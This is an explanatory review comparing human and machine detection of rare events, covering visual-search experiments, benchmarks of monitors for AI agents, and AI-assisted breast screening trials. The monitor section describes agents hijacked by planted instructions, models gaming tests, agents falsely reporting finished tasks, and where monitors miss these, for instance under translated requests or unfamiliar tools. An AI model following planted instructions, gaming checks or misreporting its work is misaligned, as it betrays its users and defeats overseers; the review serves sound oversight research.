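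Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread planted cases, which are extra displays known to contain the target, through the work. Students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In one version of the task, the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T, and pointed it out after each response. In this version, students found more of the Ts in the original 250 displays, with hardly any false alarms. In a later experiment with two targets, T and O, planted cases raised detection from 68.7% to 74.4%, and they helped even when the students got no feedback on them.

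The students improved only at finding what the experimenters planted. When every planted case was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking showed that planted cases drew people's eyes towards shapes that resembled the planted target, which may explain this. Chen and Howe mention a similar older result, in which frequent tools helped people find a rare tool, but a water bottle in 44% of the displays did not help them find a rare gun. Planted cases are therefore a poor defence against a threat that nobody has thought of. Becker and colleagues leave open whether planting a varied set of guns, knives and bombs would make people better at finding weapons in general.

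Planting enough cases is also a practical problem. Fifty planted cases among 250 real ones raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. A clinic where 0.3% of women have cancer would have to plant about one cancer for every three real patients to reach 25%. Some systems do plant cases routinely, but mainly to train and assess screeners. Airport scanners, for example, insert fictitious weapons into images of real luggage.

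Chen and Howe looked for a way to add planted cases to breast screening without adding work. In the Australian programme they had in mind, two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Having only one person read each image would free up time for the planted cases. They tested this on students, with real targets in 4% of images and enough planted ones to bring the total to 44%. When the targets were blurry discs that resembled tumours, students working alone with planted targets probably found more of them than pairs did, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, whereas the English specialists recalled fewer than 5% of women. The students' sensitivity was about the same as with double reading. Chen and Howe decided they could not recommend a clinical trial.

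Another approach, which takes fewer resources, is to make people care more. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) ran five experiments on people without medical training. Each condition had 20 people, and 4% of the images contained targets.

| What the experimenters did | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Told people falsely that they missed twice as many cancers as most | Fell | Rose |
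| Told people falsely that they made too many errors of both kinds | No clear change | Rose |
| Had people sign a pledge before searching for letters | Fell | No clear change |
| Had people sign the same pledge before searching mammograms | No clear change | No clear change |
| Stressed that the mammogram research could save lives | Fell | No clear change |

The false feedback made people more willing to report a cancer but no better at recognising one. Only the pledge in the letter search improved sensitivity. The final result looks the most useful, since people missed fewer cancers with no measurable rise in false alarms, but a small rise would be easy to overlook in groups of 20. Kunar and colleagues acknowledge that the appeal might do less for radiologists, who already know that their work saves lives.

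Rewards can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and base rate favoured different targets, the base rate had more influence.

An operator who can tolerate more false alarms has several ways to get people to report more. Far fewer methods make people better at telling events from non-events, and the clearest success among these, the planted letters, came from a task in which people almost never raise a false alarm anyway.

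### What a second look repairs

The easiest misses to repair are those where people see the target but press "absent" anyway, as they sometimes do after pressing it hundreds of times in a row. Letting them correct their last answer can remove much of the low-prevalence effect in simple searches. It doesn't in harder searches, so the misses there must have some other cause.

Showing people the same displays twice reveals how many misses are random lapses. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people missed a target both times in 4.8% of displays in one condition, about as many as chance would produce. In another condition the figure was 17.8%, more than chance alone would produce, and people tended to miss the same target again. A second look by the same person would therefore help much less in the second condition.

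Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether adding a second reader reduces the low-prevalence effect. Chen and Howe cite one in which, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. Two readers of the same stream see targets at the same low rate, so both may be too reluctant to report anything.

The hospital study is more encouraging. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 planted cancers during their ordinary work. In the later session, at least one of the six readers found each of those 15, and all six found seven of them. But these readers expected to find cancer in half the cases, and six readings per patient is more than any clinic could afford. The study also used only known cancers, so it could not reveal a blind spot that all radiologists share.

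Unlike a fixed search, people can notice things nobody told them to look for. About half of Simons and Chabris's viewers saw the gorilla while counting passes, and four of the radiologists saw the one in the lung scans. These are poor detection rates, but software that scores lung scans only for nodules cannot report a gorilla at all. According to research that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite, experienced readers can also sense that an image is abnormal before they know what is wrong with it, sometimes within a quarter of a second.

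People can also notice when they are unsure. Donnelly and colleagues explain that an airport screener may reject a bag without having seen a weapon in it, because too many objects overlap for her to rule one out. A coworker then searches the bag by hand. A program that only compares shapes with a list of weapons would clear the same bag, unless its developers had included a rule for clutter.

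## Benchmark tests of automated monitors

Researchers test monitors on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of inputs whose correct answers are already known. They can run many models on the same cases and count both misses and false alarms. However, the mix of cases is often unrealistic. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of software that monitors AI agents. In the test sets that contained both normal and anomalous cases, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total, far more than most operators would expect to meet.

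### Rare events

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as an email program or a payment service. If something it reads contains planted instructions, the agent may follow those instead of its user's, which security researchers call hijacking. Abbasi and colleagues tested monitors that review the record of each finished session and flag any in which the agent seems to have been hijacked.

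A monitor's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well it ranks hijacked sessions above harmless ones. It is the probability that a random hijacked session gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. One classifier, which looked at the tools an agent used and at features such as session length, reached 0.879. Abbasi and colleagues fixed its threshold on the training data and calculated that, if 2% of sessions were hijacked, then out of 1,000 sessions it would flag about 15 of the 20 hijacked ones and 188 of the 980 harmless ones, so 7.6% of its flags would be correct.

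The two figures are compatible because AUROC compares one hijacked session with one harmless session, whereas this operator has 49 harmless sessions for every hijacked one. Precision also depends on which harmless sessions the test includes. About a quarter of those in this benchmark, AgentDrift, were "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are easy to mistake for attacks.

| Harmless sessions in the test | Share wrongly flagged | Precision at a 2% base rate |
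|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ones only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| The benchmark's mix, 27% hard | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard ones only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

Precision varies threefold even when the monitor, threshold and base rate stay the same. An operator whose agents do unusual but legitimate work should probably expect precision nearer to that in the bottom row. Some sessions are also hard to classify as harmless or not. The classifier flagged 22% of sessions in which somebody tried and failed to hijack the agent. Its training data labels all such sessions as negatives, but an operator might well want to see them.

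A benchmark can make a monitor look much better than it is. One classifier that read the full text of each session reached an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift with no false alarms. It had mostly learned how the benchmark's creators generated their data. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training sessions and in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, the same classifier scored 0.520, and none of the classifiers trained on AgentDrift did better than chance.

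AlignmentCheck, a monitor that had no training on either benchmark, did much better. It is a published prompt that instructs a language model to check whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. On AgentDojo it reached an AUROC of 0.93 with either Llama 3.3 70B or Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model. Its precision still varied widely between benchmarks. With Sonnet 5.5, it wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions in AgentDojo and 31% in AgentDrift. At a 2% base rate, those results imply a precision of 32% and 5% respectively. The 32% estimate is uncertain, with a range of 20% to 59%, partly because AgentDojo supplied only 392 harmless sessions. Operators would have to test the monitor on their own traffic to find out which estimate is closer to the precision they would get.

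### Misses against false alarms

Some monitors err mainly by missing events and others by raising false alarms. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models on 1,505 pairs of answers or action records from AI systems. In each pair, one contained misbehaviour, such as insecure code or a trick to pass a test without doing the work, and the other was harmless. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%.

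The models that missed fewer cases tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash missed few cases but raised somewhat more false alarms, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flagged a large share of the harmless cases. Yang and colleagues describe this as an inherent tension between safety and usefulness. Under signal detection theory, any single monitor faces such a trade-off as its threshold moves. Across different monitors, however, the correlation accounts for less than a third of the variation. Models also differ in ability, and GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast did comparatively well on both kinds of error.

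Changing the prompt can move a model along the same trade-off between misses and false alarms. When Yang and colleagues required the models to quote evidence for each flag, the models missed fewer open breaches of safety rules, but false alarms on those tasks rose sharply. A model that has to quote evidence will often pick out a passage as suspicious even when the text is harmless.

Language models that check chip designs lean heavily towards false alarms. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, collected 114 specifications, each with one design that met it and one that didn't. Twelve models saw one design at a time and had to call it correct or buggy. These are six of them:

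| Model | Buggy designs missed | Correct designs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% |

The twelve monitors missed 59 bugs in 1,368 verdicts on buggy designs and rejected 325 correct designs in another 1,368 verdicts. Llama 3.3 70B accounts for about half of the misses. GPT-4.1 missed fewer bugs than Claude Haiku 5.5, but only because it rejected most designs. Under the bell-curve model, d′, which measures how well a monitor distinguishes buggy designs from correct ones, is about 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 3.9 for Haiku. The mistaken rejections were often based on a misapplied rule of the design language or a requirement that was not in the specification.

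Some of these false alarms came from the answer format. Mahmud's standard format put the verdict before the reason, and in 15 responses the model's reasoning then led to the opposite verdict. Gemma 4 31B, for instance, marked a design correct and then explained that it was buggy. When Mahmud asked the models to trace the logic step by step before giving a verdict, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct designs. The same instruction did not help when the verdict still came first.

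### Planted errors

In other tests, language models approved nearly everything. In autumn 2024, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check a table of information that a person had copied from ten documents (*Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, 2025). Claude called the entries accurate and suggested small improvements. The researchers then added deliberate errors to the table and asked Claude to check it again.

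The model passed nine of ten wrong publication dates as correct. It also approved all seven wrong descriptions of a document's policy goal and missed both a swap of two columns and a swap of rows. It caught one of four random sentences inserted into the table, and gave page numbers where two of the others supposedly appeared. By Stewart-Evans and colleagues' count, it found 2 of 39 errors (5%). That rate is mainly of historical interest because the test covered only one model, now old, and ten documents. A reader of the model's feedback would have had trouble telling the correct table from the corrupted one, because it gave assurances that the entries were right in both cases.

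A larger test gave a similar result. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, after checking that each error was detectable. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, then reviewed the papers. They caught 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when also told to cross-check numbers and figures.

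With text-only input and the ordinary prompt, Pixtral-Large caught 36% of the numbers that contradicted a result elsewhere in the paper, and Qwen2.5-VL caught 1%. Neither caught any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with model size when the paper's table shows it rising.

Most models in Mahmud's test missed fewer than 4% of bugs, while Alharbi's missed 88% of errors. Mahmud mostly used newer models and gave them one short design and one narrow question. Alharbi's models had to assess a whole paper, and finding errors was only part of the job. The two studies can't show which difference matters most, but the gain from the cross-checking instruction suggests that the question explains part of the gap. A low miss rate on a narrow question is therefore weak evidence about a monitor whose job is to notice anything wrong.

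Planted errors can also be too easy to catch. For 42 of the designs, Mahmud had both a real bug, which a language model had introduced while writing the design, and an artificial one, made by changing a single operation. In 504 checks of each kind, the twelve models missed the real bug 28 times and the artificial one 9 times, so a test with only artificial bugs would have understated the miss rate by a factor of about three. Mahmud suggests that an artificial bug stands out as a single change, whereas a real one is surrounded by model-written code that looks right.

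A benchmark's answer key can also be wrong. Mahmud found six designs labelled as buggy that worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. These six accounted for half of all the apparent misses. Until Mahmud removed them, most models seemed especially poor at detecting one code generator's bugs, missing 30% to 50% of them.

### Repeated and shared errors

Asking the same model again rarely changes its answer, which suggests that its errors are more systematic than random. Mahmud drew five answers per design from each of three models, with some randomness in the wording, and all five verdicts agreed in 93% to 94% of cases. Taking a majority vote left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. Abbasi and colleagues repeated 500 calls to AlignmentCheck with each of its two models and got the same conclusion 97% of the time.

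In several studies, different models often err on the same inputs. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates, where an answer could be off by a factor of ten. The errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, and those of two different models at 0.591. With a correlation of 0.591, averaging thirty models helps about as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones.

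*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer and between models that were individually accurate. The study of numerical estimates found no clear difference between models of one family and the rest. Buying a second monitor from another company may therefore help less than it seems, though the two studies' results differ on how much the company matters.

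*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between each pair of models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. Among human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from separate research, so the comparison is loose. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone makes every forecast wrong in the same direction.

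*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of them.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions. Nearly every model picks certain wrong options, so two models can make the same mistake without having much else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this. When both of an operator's monitors miss an input, the harm is the same whatever the cause. But the cause affects the remedy, because replacing one of the models won't help much with an input that they all get wrong.

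None of those five studies tests monitors. A monitor usually has only two verdicts to choose from, so agreement on a particular wrong answer doesn't translate directly into a rate of joint misses. There is less evidence on monitors themselves. When Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the same AlignmentCheck prompt, their agreement on which sessions to flag had a kappa of 0.69 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa also counts the sessions both models got right, so it doesn't show how many hijacks both missed.

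In Mahmud's tests, at least half of the twelve models erred on the same 22 of the 114 pairs of designs, but all twelve erred on only one design, whose specification didn't match the supposedly correct answer. A vote among three models from different companies did no better than the best single model, which was already right 97.4% of the time.

### A classifier and a language model

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared two monitors for detecting what it calls false success, when an agent reports that it has finished a task but hasn't. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that her refund has gone through when the database contains no refund. One monitor was a small classifier that uses the frequency of words and word pairs. The other was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which read the conversation without its closing message and judged whether the agent had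 completed the task. When each monitor flagged 10% of conversations, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and Claude caught 13%.

Part of the gap comes from how the monitors were tested. The precision figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test conversations were false successes, against about 45% of the language model's. When 45% of conversations are false successes, a monitor that flags 10% of conversations can catch at most about 22% of the false successes. AUROC gives a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the base rate, and the classifier is still clearly better, at 0.83 against 0.64 for the language model.

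The models that Advani tested as judges treated confident wording as a sign of success, whether or not the agent had done the job. Even with the full task specification, which the agent itself had not seen, Sonnet 4.5's AUROC stayed at about 0.63. The classifier, by contrast, had learned from labelled examples which wording went with false success. Advani had identified false successes partly by phrases in the agent's closing message, which could have given a word-counting classifier an unfair advantage, but a version trained without the closing messages did almost as well.

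The two monitors' scores correlated at 0.41, and each caught some false successes that the other missed. Combining them, with three-quarters of the weight on the classifier, raised AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855. Advani calls the gain modest, and an operator would have to weigh it against the time added by the language-model call, which takes about four seconds, compared with a thousandth of a second for the classifier.

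### Language, length and context

A monitor can also work well for some users and badly for others. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards, monitors that can block an agent's action before it happens. They translated the user's request from English into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and kept everything else the same, including the action and the correct verdict. Any change in a guard's verdict beyond its normal variation must therefore come from the language of the request.

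Most of the small and openly available guards changed some verdicts, generally more in languages that are rarer in training data. Whether a guard missed more attacks or blocked more harmless actions tended to depend on its size. Nemotron Nano 9B, a small model, detected 7.4 percentage points fewer attacks when the request was in Amharic instead of English. The larger Nemotron 3.5 30B detected about as many attacks as in English but blocked 5 percentage points more harmless actions. An evaluation only in English would show neither problem.

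The benchmark has only 58 different requests, and a few long ones caused most of the changes, which the averages don't show. When one request was translated into Turkish, a guard called TS-Guard went from blocking 12% of the agent's steps to 92%. Rewording the requests in English had much less effect than translating them.

The strongest models' verdicts barely changed across languages. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no significant change in the three languages it was tested in. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave identical verdicts in all five, but it also did so when Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request altogether, so it was apparently judging the action without using the request. That was enough for this benchmark, but it would be a weakness wherever the same action is harmful unless the user asked for it.

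Longer or more complicated inputs also seem to make monitors less accurate, although the evidence is indirect. In Mahmud's test, long designs with several interacting parts drew the most false alarms. Alharbi's models caught fewer errors when they received a paper's figures along with its text. In one of Advani's tests, Sonnet 4.5 had to tell false successes from failures that the agent admitted. Its AUROC fell from 0.37 when it saw only the agent's actions to 0.29 when Advani added the task description. Both values are below 0.5, so the model tended to rank the cases the wrong way round.

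Monitors also have difficulty with harm that isn't confined to one passage. In some AutoMonitor-Bench cases, a model distorts its reasoning to agree with a hint in the question. Most monitors missed many of these cases, and requiring them to quote evidence helped little. Yang and colleagues think this is because the distortion runs through the whole answer, so there may be no single passage to quote. None of these studies varied the length of the input or the spread of the harm while holding everything else fixed, so they don't show how fast detection falls as an input grows.

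### New tools and new kinds of misbehaviour

Monitors also face inputs that their developers did not have when building them. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by hiding the names of tools from their classifiers at test time. The classifier that reached 0.879 wrongly flagged 19% of harmless sessions when every tool was familiar and 66% when none was. For a neural network that read the sequence of tools, the rate rose from 4.5% to 74%. The network was the better of the two at first, but lost its lead before half the tools were unfamiliar. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely prevented the rise in the network's false alarms, keeping them between 5% and 7%.

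An operator would quickly notice a flood of false alarms, but a falling detection rate is easier to overlook. One monitor, trained without any banking sessions, had a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks but caught only 35% of those in banking sessions.

Advani's classifier lost accuracy over time as well. After training on agents from 2024, it had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.73 on newer ones, although the benchmark had also changed. Moving it between airline and retail conversations reduced accuracy by about as much. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, a simple version of the classifier recovered to an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.83, so regular relabelling may be an easy repair.

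Training a monitor on known misbehaviour can make it worse at detecting kinds it has not seen. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of insecure code, and its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero. The same model then missed 86% of code that games its tests, a failure that an operator who tested it only on insecure code would not have found. After training on their full collection of 153,581 examples, the model missed 70% of a kind of gaming that was not in the training data, compared with 49% before any of this training.

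### Does rarity itself cause misses?

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, but it isn't clear that language models do. The 7.6% precision for rare hijacks is no evidence either way, because Abbasi and colleagues measured detection on a set that was about half attacks and then calculated the precision at a 2% base rate. Their calculation assumes that the detection rate doesn't change with the base rate, which is safe for a monitor that scores each session separately, because earlier sessions can't affect later scores.

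When a language model screens a long series of inputs in one conversation, it rereads the earlier inputs with each new one, so a long run of harmless inputs could in principle make it more likely to classify the next one as harmless. The rarity of real events could also have an effect during training, if the developer supplies few examples of them.

The closest experiment, Mao's *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), is small and addresses a related question. Three small models (qwen3:8b, llama3.1:8b and mistral:7b) used the same tool repeatedly, and the tool failed at random, at rates from 20% down to 0.01% of calls. Mao expected the models to explain failures at greater length as failures became rarer, and then to stop treating them as remarkable.

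When the models had to explain each failure immediately, their explanations were longest, at 28 words, when 5% of calls failed. Explanation length settled at 17 to 19 words at the three lowest failure rates and did not collapse. The models' stated confidence rose unevenly, from about 53% at the highest failure rate to between 70% and 100% at the lowest rates. The original runs produced no failures at the lowest rates, so Mao forced some in a second series.

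Mao measured how models describe a failure when prompted to explain it, but did not count misses. A direct test could repeat the 2005 experiment in which people searched for tools, with a model instead of people, and compare how many of the same real events the model missed when they were common and when they were rare.

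## Clinical studies in which people and software read the same cases

Breast screening allows the most direct comparison between people and a monitor, because people already examine every image. In Germany and many other countries, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, this work involves reading hundreds of images a week, most without any sign of cancer. Researchers can run software on the same images and see where its findings differ from the radiologists'.

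Many missed cancers are also discovered later. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the woman's next scheduled examination, for instance because she has found a lump. Screening programmes record these cancers, which gives them a partial count of their misses. Most monitors have no such count.

The count of interval cancers leaves out some misses and includes some cancers that no reader could have seen. Readers can miss a slow-growing tumour that is then found at the next screening round, where it counts as a success. Other interval cancers were invisible, or did not exist yet, at the time of the screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), three Norwegian radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 interval cancers, knowing where each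 tumour had later appeared. The tumour was obvious in 8 cases (17%). In 19 (41%), they found nothing at the site that would have justified calling the woman back, and the other 19 fell in between. Even the 17% may be too high, since a faint shadow looks more suspicious to someone who knows that a tumour later appeared there.

### The MASAI trial

Sweden's MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of software in a breast screening programme. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software gave each examination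 a risk score and marked suspicious places on the images. One radiologist then read the low-risk and intermediate-risk examinations, and two read the high-risk ones, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That is about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, which is consistent with the 44% cut in reading reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

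The table shows what happened over the next two years. Its first row comes from an earlier analysis of the trial, summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not recall for further tests.

| | Software with one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
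| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main aim was to show that the new arrangement was not much worse than the old one, which the researchers defined as a rise in interval cancers of less than 20%. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its aim. The difference of 11 interval cancers among more than 100,000 women could easily be chance, so Lund University's announcement of "fewer missed cancer cases" overstated the result. The software group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues offer these counts only as description.

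The difference in detection rate is less likely to be chance (p = 0.031), but it is easy to misread. The rate is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that were found at screening. Judging by the percentages, radiologists found about 338 cancers at screening in the software group and 262 in the control group, a difference of about 76, but the software group had only 11 fewer interval cancers.

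Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with tumours in each group. If all 76 additional cancers had been future interval cancers, the number of interval cancers would have fallen from 93 to 17, far more than it did. Most of the 76 were therefore probably tumours of a kind that stayed hidden in the control group for the whole two years, so a detection rate can rise a good deal with little change in the number of interval cancers. Radiologists may find some of these hidden tumours at the next round, and others might never cause symptoms. Finding the additional cancers early may still have helped, since Lund University describes them as mostly small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes.

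MASAI compares people using software with two people working without it. A radiologist read every examination in both groups, so the trial can't show how many cancers the software would have missed on its own. It also can't separate the benefit of giving the riskiest images a second reader from the benefit of the software's marks. Gommers said in a statement that the study does not support replacing health-care professionals, according to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*. The researchers also acknowledged that they had used one type of mammography machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. England has since launched a trial planned to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

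Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing software alone. Two radiologists and the software each read the same mammograms, and the radiologists did not see the software's results. Reading by the software alone led to 0.98 times as many detected cancers as reading by the two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). However, the software only chose which examinations radiologists would discuss at a meeting.

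### A million Norwegian examinations

Software did not clear any women without a human reader in these trials, but researchers can calculate from old images what would have happened if it had. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues ran a commercial program called Vara on examinations done at ten Norwegian centres between 2004 and 2021 (*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, 2025). Two radiologists had read each examination at the time. Screening detected 5,977 cancers, and 1,812 interval cancers followed.

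| Share of examinations the software clears | Screen-detected cancers among them | Interval cancers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scored 50% | 21 (0.4%) | 342 (18.9%) |
| Lowest-scored 70% | 107 (1.8%) | 625 (34.5%) |
| Lowest-scored 80% | 200 (3.4%) | 838 (46.3%) |
| Lowest-scored 90% | 423 (7.1%) | 1,116 (61.6%) |

If the software had cleared the lowest-scored 70%, radiologists would have had about 712,000 fewer examinations to read. They would have missed 107 of the cancers they found, or one for every 6,700 examinations left unread. The detection rate would have dropped from 76.7% to a little over 75%. The 625 interval cancers would not be additional misses, because the radiologists had not found those either.

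The highest-scored 3% of examinations contained 81.5% of the screen-detected cancers but only 19.0% (344) of the interval cancers. That is still about six times as many as a random 3% would contain, so the software was responding to something that the radiologists had passed over. Both radiologists had given 226 of these 344 examinations the lowest possible suspicion score.

Hovda and colleagues estimate that if radiologists' consensus meetings also covered the 1% of examinations the software scored highest, the share of examinations discussed would rise from 8.8% to 9.2%. The roughly 4,000 extra discussions would catch at most 96 interval cancers that neither radiologist had already picked out. The true number would probably be smaller, because the software scored each examination as a whole, and a high score could have come from a harmless spot in the other breast.

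More than a third of the interval cancers were among the lowest-scored 70% of examinations, where no practical threshold would catch them. Many were probably not visible at screening. The low-scoring interval cancers were more often of the highest grade than the high-scoring ones (39% against 25%) and more often triple-negative, an aggressive type (19% against 7%). Hovda and colleagues take this as a sign that the low-scoring cancers grew fast.

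### Cancers that only one of them finds

Each Norwegian list is one-sided as a test of whether people and software miss different cancers. People found all the screen-detected cancers, so the software cannot do better on that list, and they did not find the interval cancers, so it cannot do worse on that one. The test needs both lists, with the software set to the same threshold for each.

*Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) reviews seven studies of software reading on its own. One of them counts both the cancers that only radiologists found and those that only the software flagged. It covered 122,969 examinations in Norway, of which the software flagged about one in ten. The software missed 99 of the 752 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and it flagged 92 of the 205 interval cancers. The two groups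 are almost the same size, so people and software seem to miss partly different cancers. But the software raised 11,638 false alarms, on 9.5% of all examinations, while radiologists in Hovda and colleagues' study recalled only about 3% of women.

Zeng and colleagues express misses as a share of all examinations, which makes them look very rare because fewer than 1% of the women had cancer. Their pooled figure is 0.12% at the threshold used in the Norwegian study. In that study, the software missed 212 cancers, or 0.17% of the examinations and 22% of the cancers.

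*An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compares cancers that radiologists missed with cancers that a commercial program missed. Fourteen radiologists looked at 26 cancers on which people and the program had disagreed, drawn from 1,829 examinations that 39 other radiologists had read in earlier experiments. The program had missed 15 of these cancers, with a median size of 9 mm, and people had missed the other 11, with a median size of 21 mm.

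Van Winkel and colleagues suggest that the original readers may have overlooked the cancers they missed, because those cancers also looked more suspicious to the 14 radiologists. The software's misses were more likely classification errors, in which it processed the tumour but scored it below the threshold, sometimes only slightly. That would match the difference between search errors and decision errors in radiology.

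The evidence for this is thin. Ten of the 11 cancers that people missed came from one centre, in Padua, and nobody knows why. A single radiologist measured the tumours, at locations the other readers had chosen by majority. The definitions are also loose. A cancer was counted as missed by people if at least one reader had missed it, even if all the others had found it. It was counted as missed by the software if the software had missed it and at least one reader had found it, even if most readers had missed it too. The 21 mm cancers may therefore be ones that an occasional reader overlooked, and a second reader would probably have caught many of them.

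Larger studies support only the finding that software tends to miss smaller cancers. Among the invasive cancers that Norwegian radiologists found at screening, the median size was 10 mm in the examinations that Hovda and colleagues' software scored lowest and 13 mm in those it scored highest. In the study of 122,969 examinations, the cancers that the software missed also tended to be smaller than the ones it caught. These studies don't show that people miss larger cancers. Doctors measure an interval cancer when they diagnose it, often more than a year after the screening, and by then it has grown.

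Apart from size, no feature reliably describes the cancers that software misses. In a Swedish study that Zeng and colleagues review, an early version of one program missed seven cancers, six of which were spiculated masses (lumps with spikes radiating from them). In Hovda and colleagues' data, another program scored spiculated masses comparatively well, and its low-scored cancers were more often plain masses or asymmetries. Such findings often turn out to be harmless, and radiologists can compare them with the woman's earlier images. The kinds of cancer that software misses may therefore differ between programs, or even between versions of the same program. Some of the low scores were plainly wrong, since both radiologists had independently rated 12 of the 107 low-scored cancers as at least moderately suspicious.

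### Cancers that neither finds

Some cancers that both radiologists and software miss are found by other means. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* describes a South Korean group in which this happened often. The study covers 454 cancers that had appeared in survivors' other breast. Doctors in South Korea commonly check survivors with ultrasound as well as mammography.

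| | Radiologists found it on the mammogram | Radiologists did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged it | 205 | 66 | 271 |
| Software did not | 38 | 145 | 183 |
| Total | 243 | 211 | 454 |

The software missed 40% of these cancers and the radiologists missed 46%. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 85 of the same cancers. They missed 145 of the same cancers, so the covariance of their misses is strongly positive. A tumour that doesn't show on a mammogram is an extreme example of an input that is hard for both people and software.

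Even so, adding the software would help. Together, the radiologists and the software found 309 of the 454 cancers, or 68%, against 54% for the radiologists alone. The 68% figure assumes that somebody acts on every correct flag from either of them, and it leaves out false alarms.

*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* reports that the cancers its software failed to locate were also hard for people. The software failed to locate 13 malignant lesions, 4% of the total, and human readers had a median error rate of 63% on the same lesions. A second human reader would therefore catch some of the software's misses, but considerably fewer than the readers' overall accuracy would suggest.

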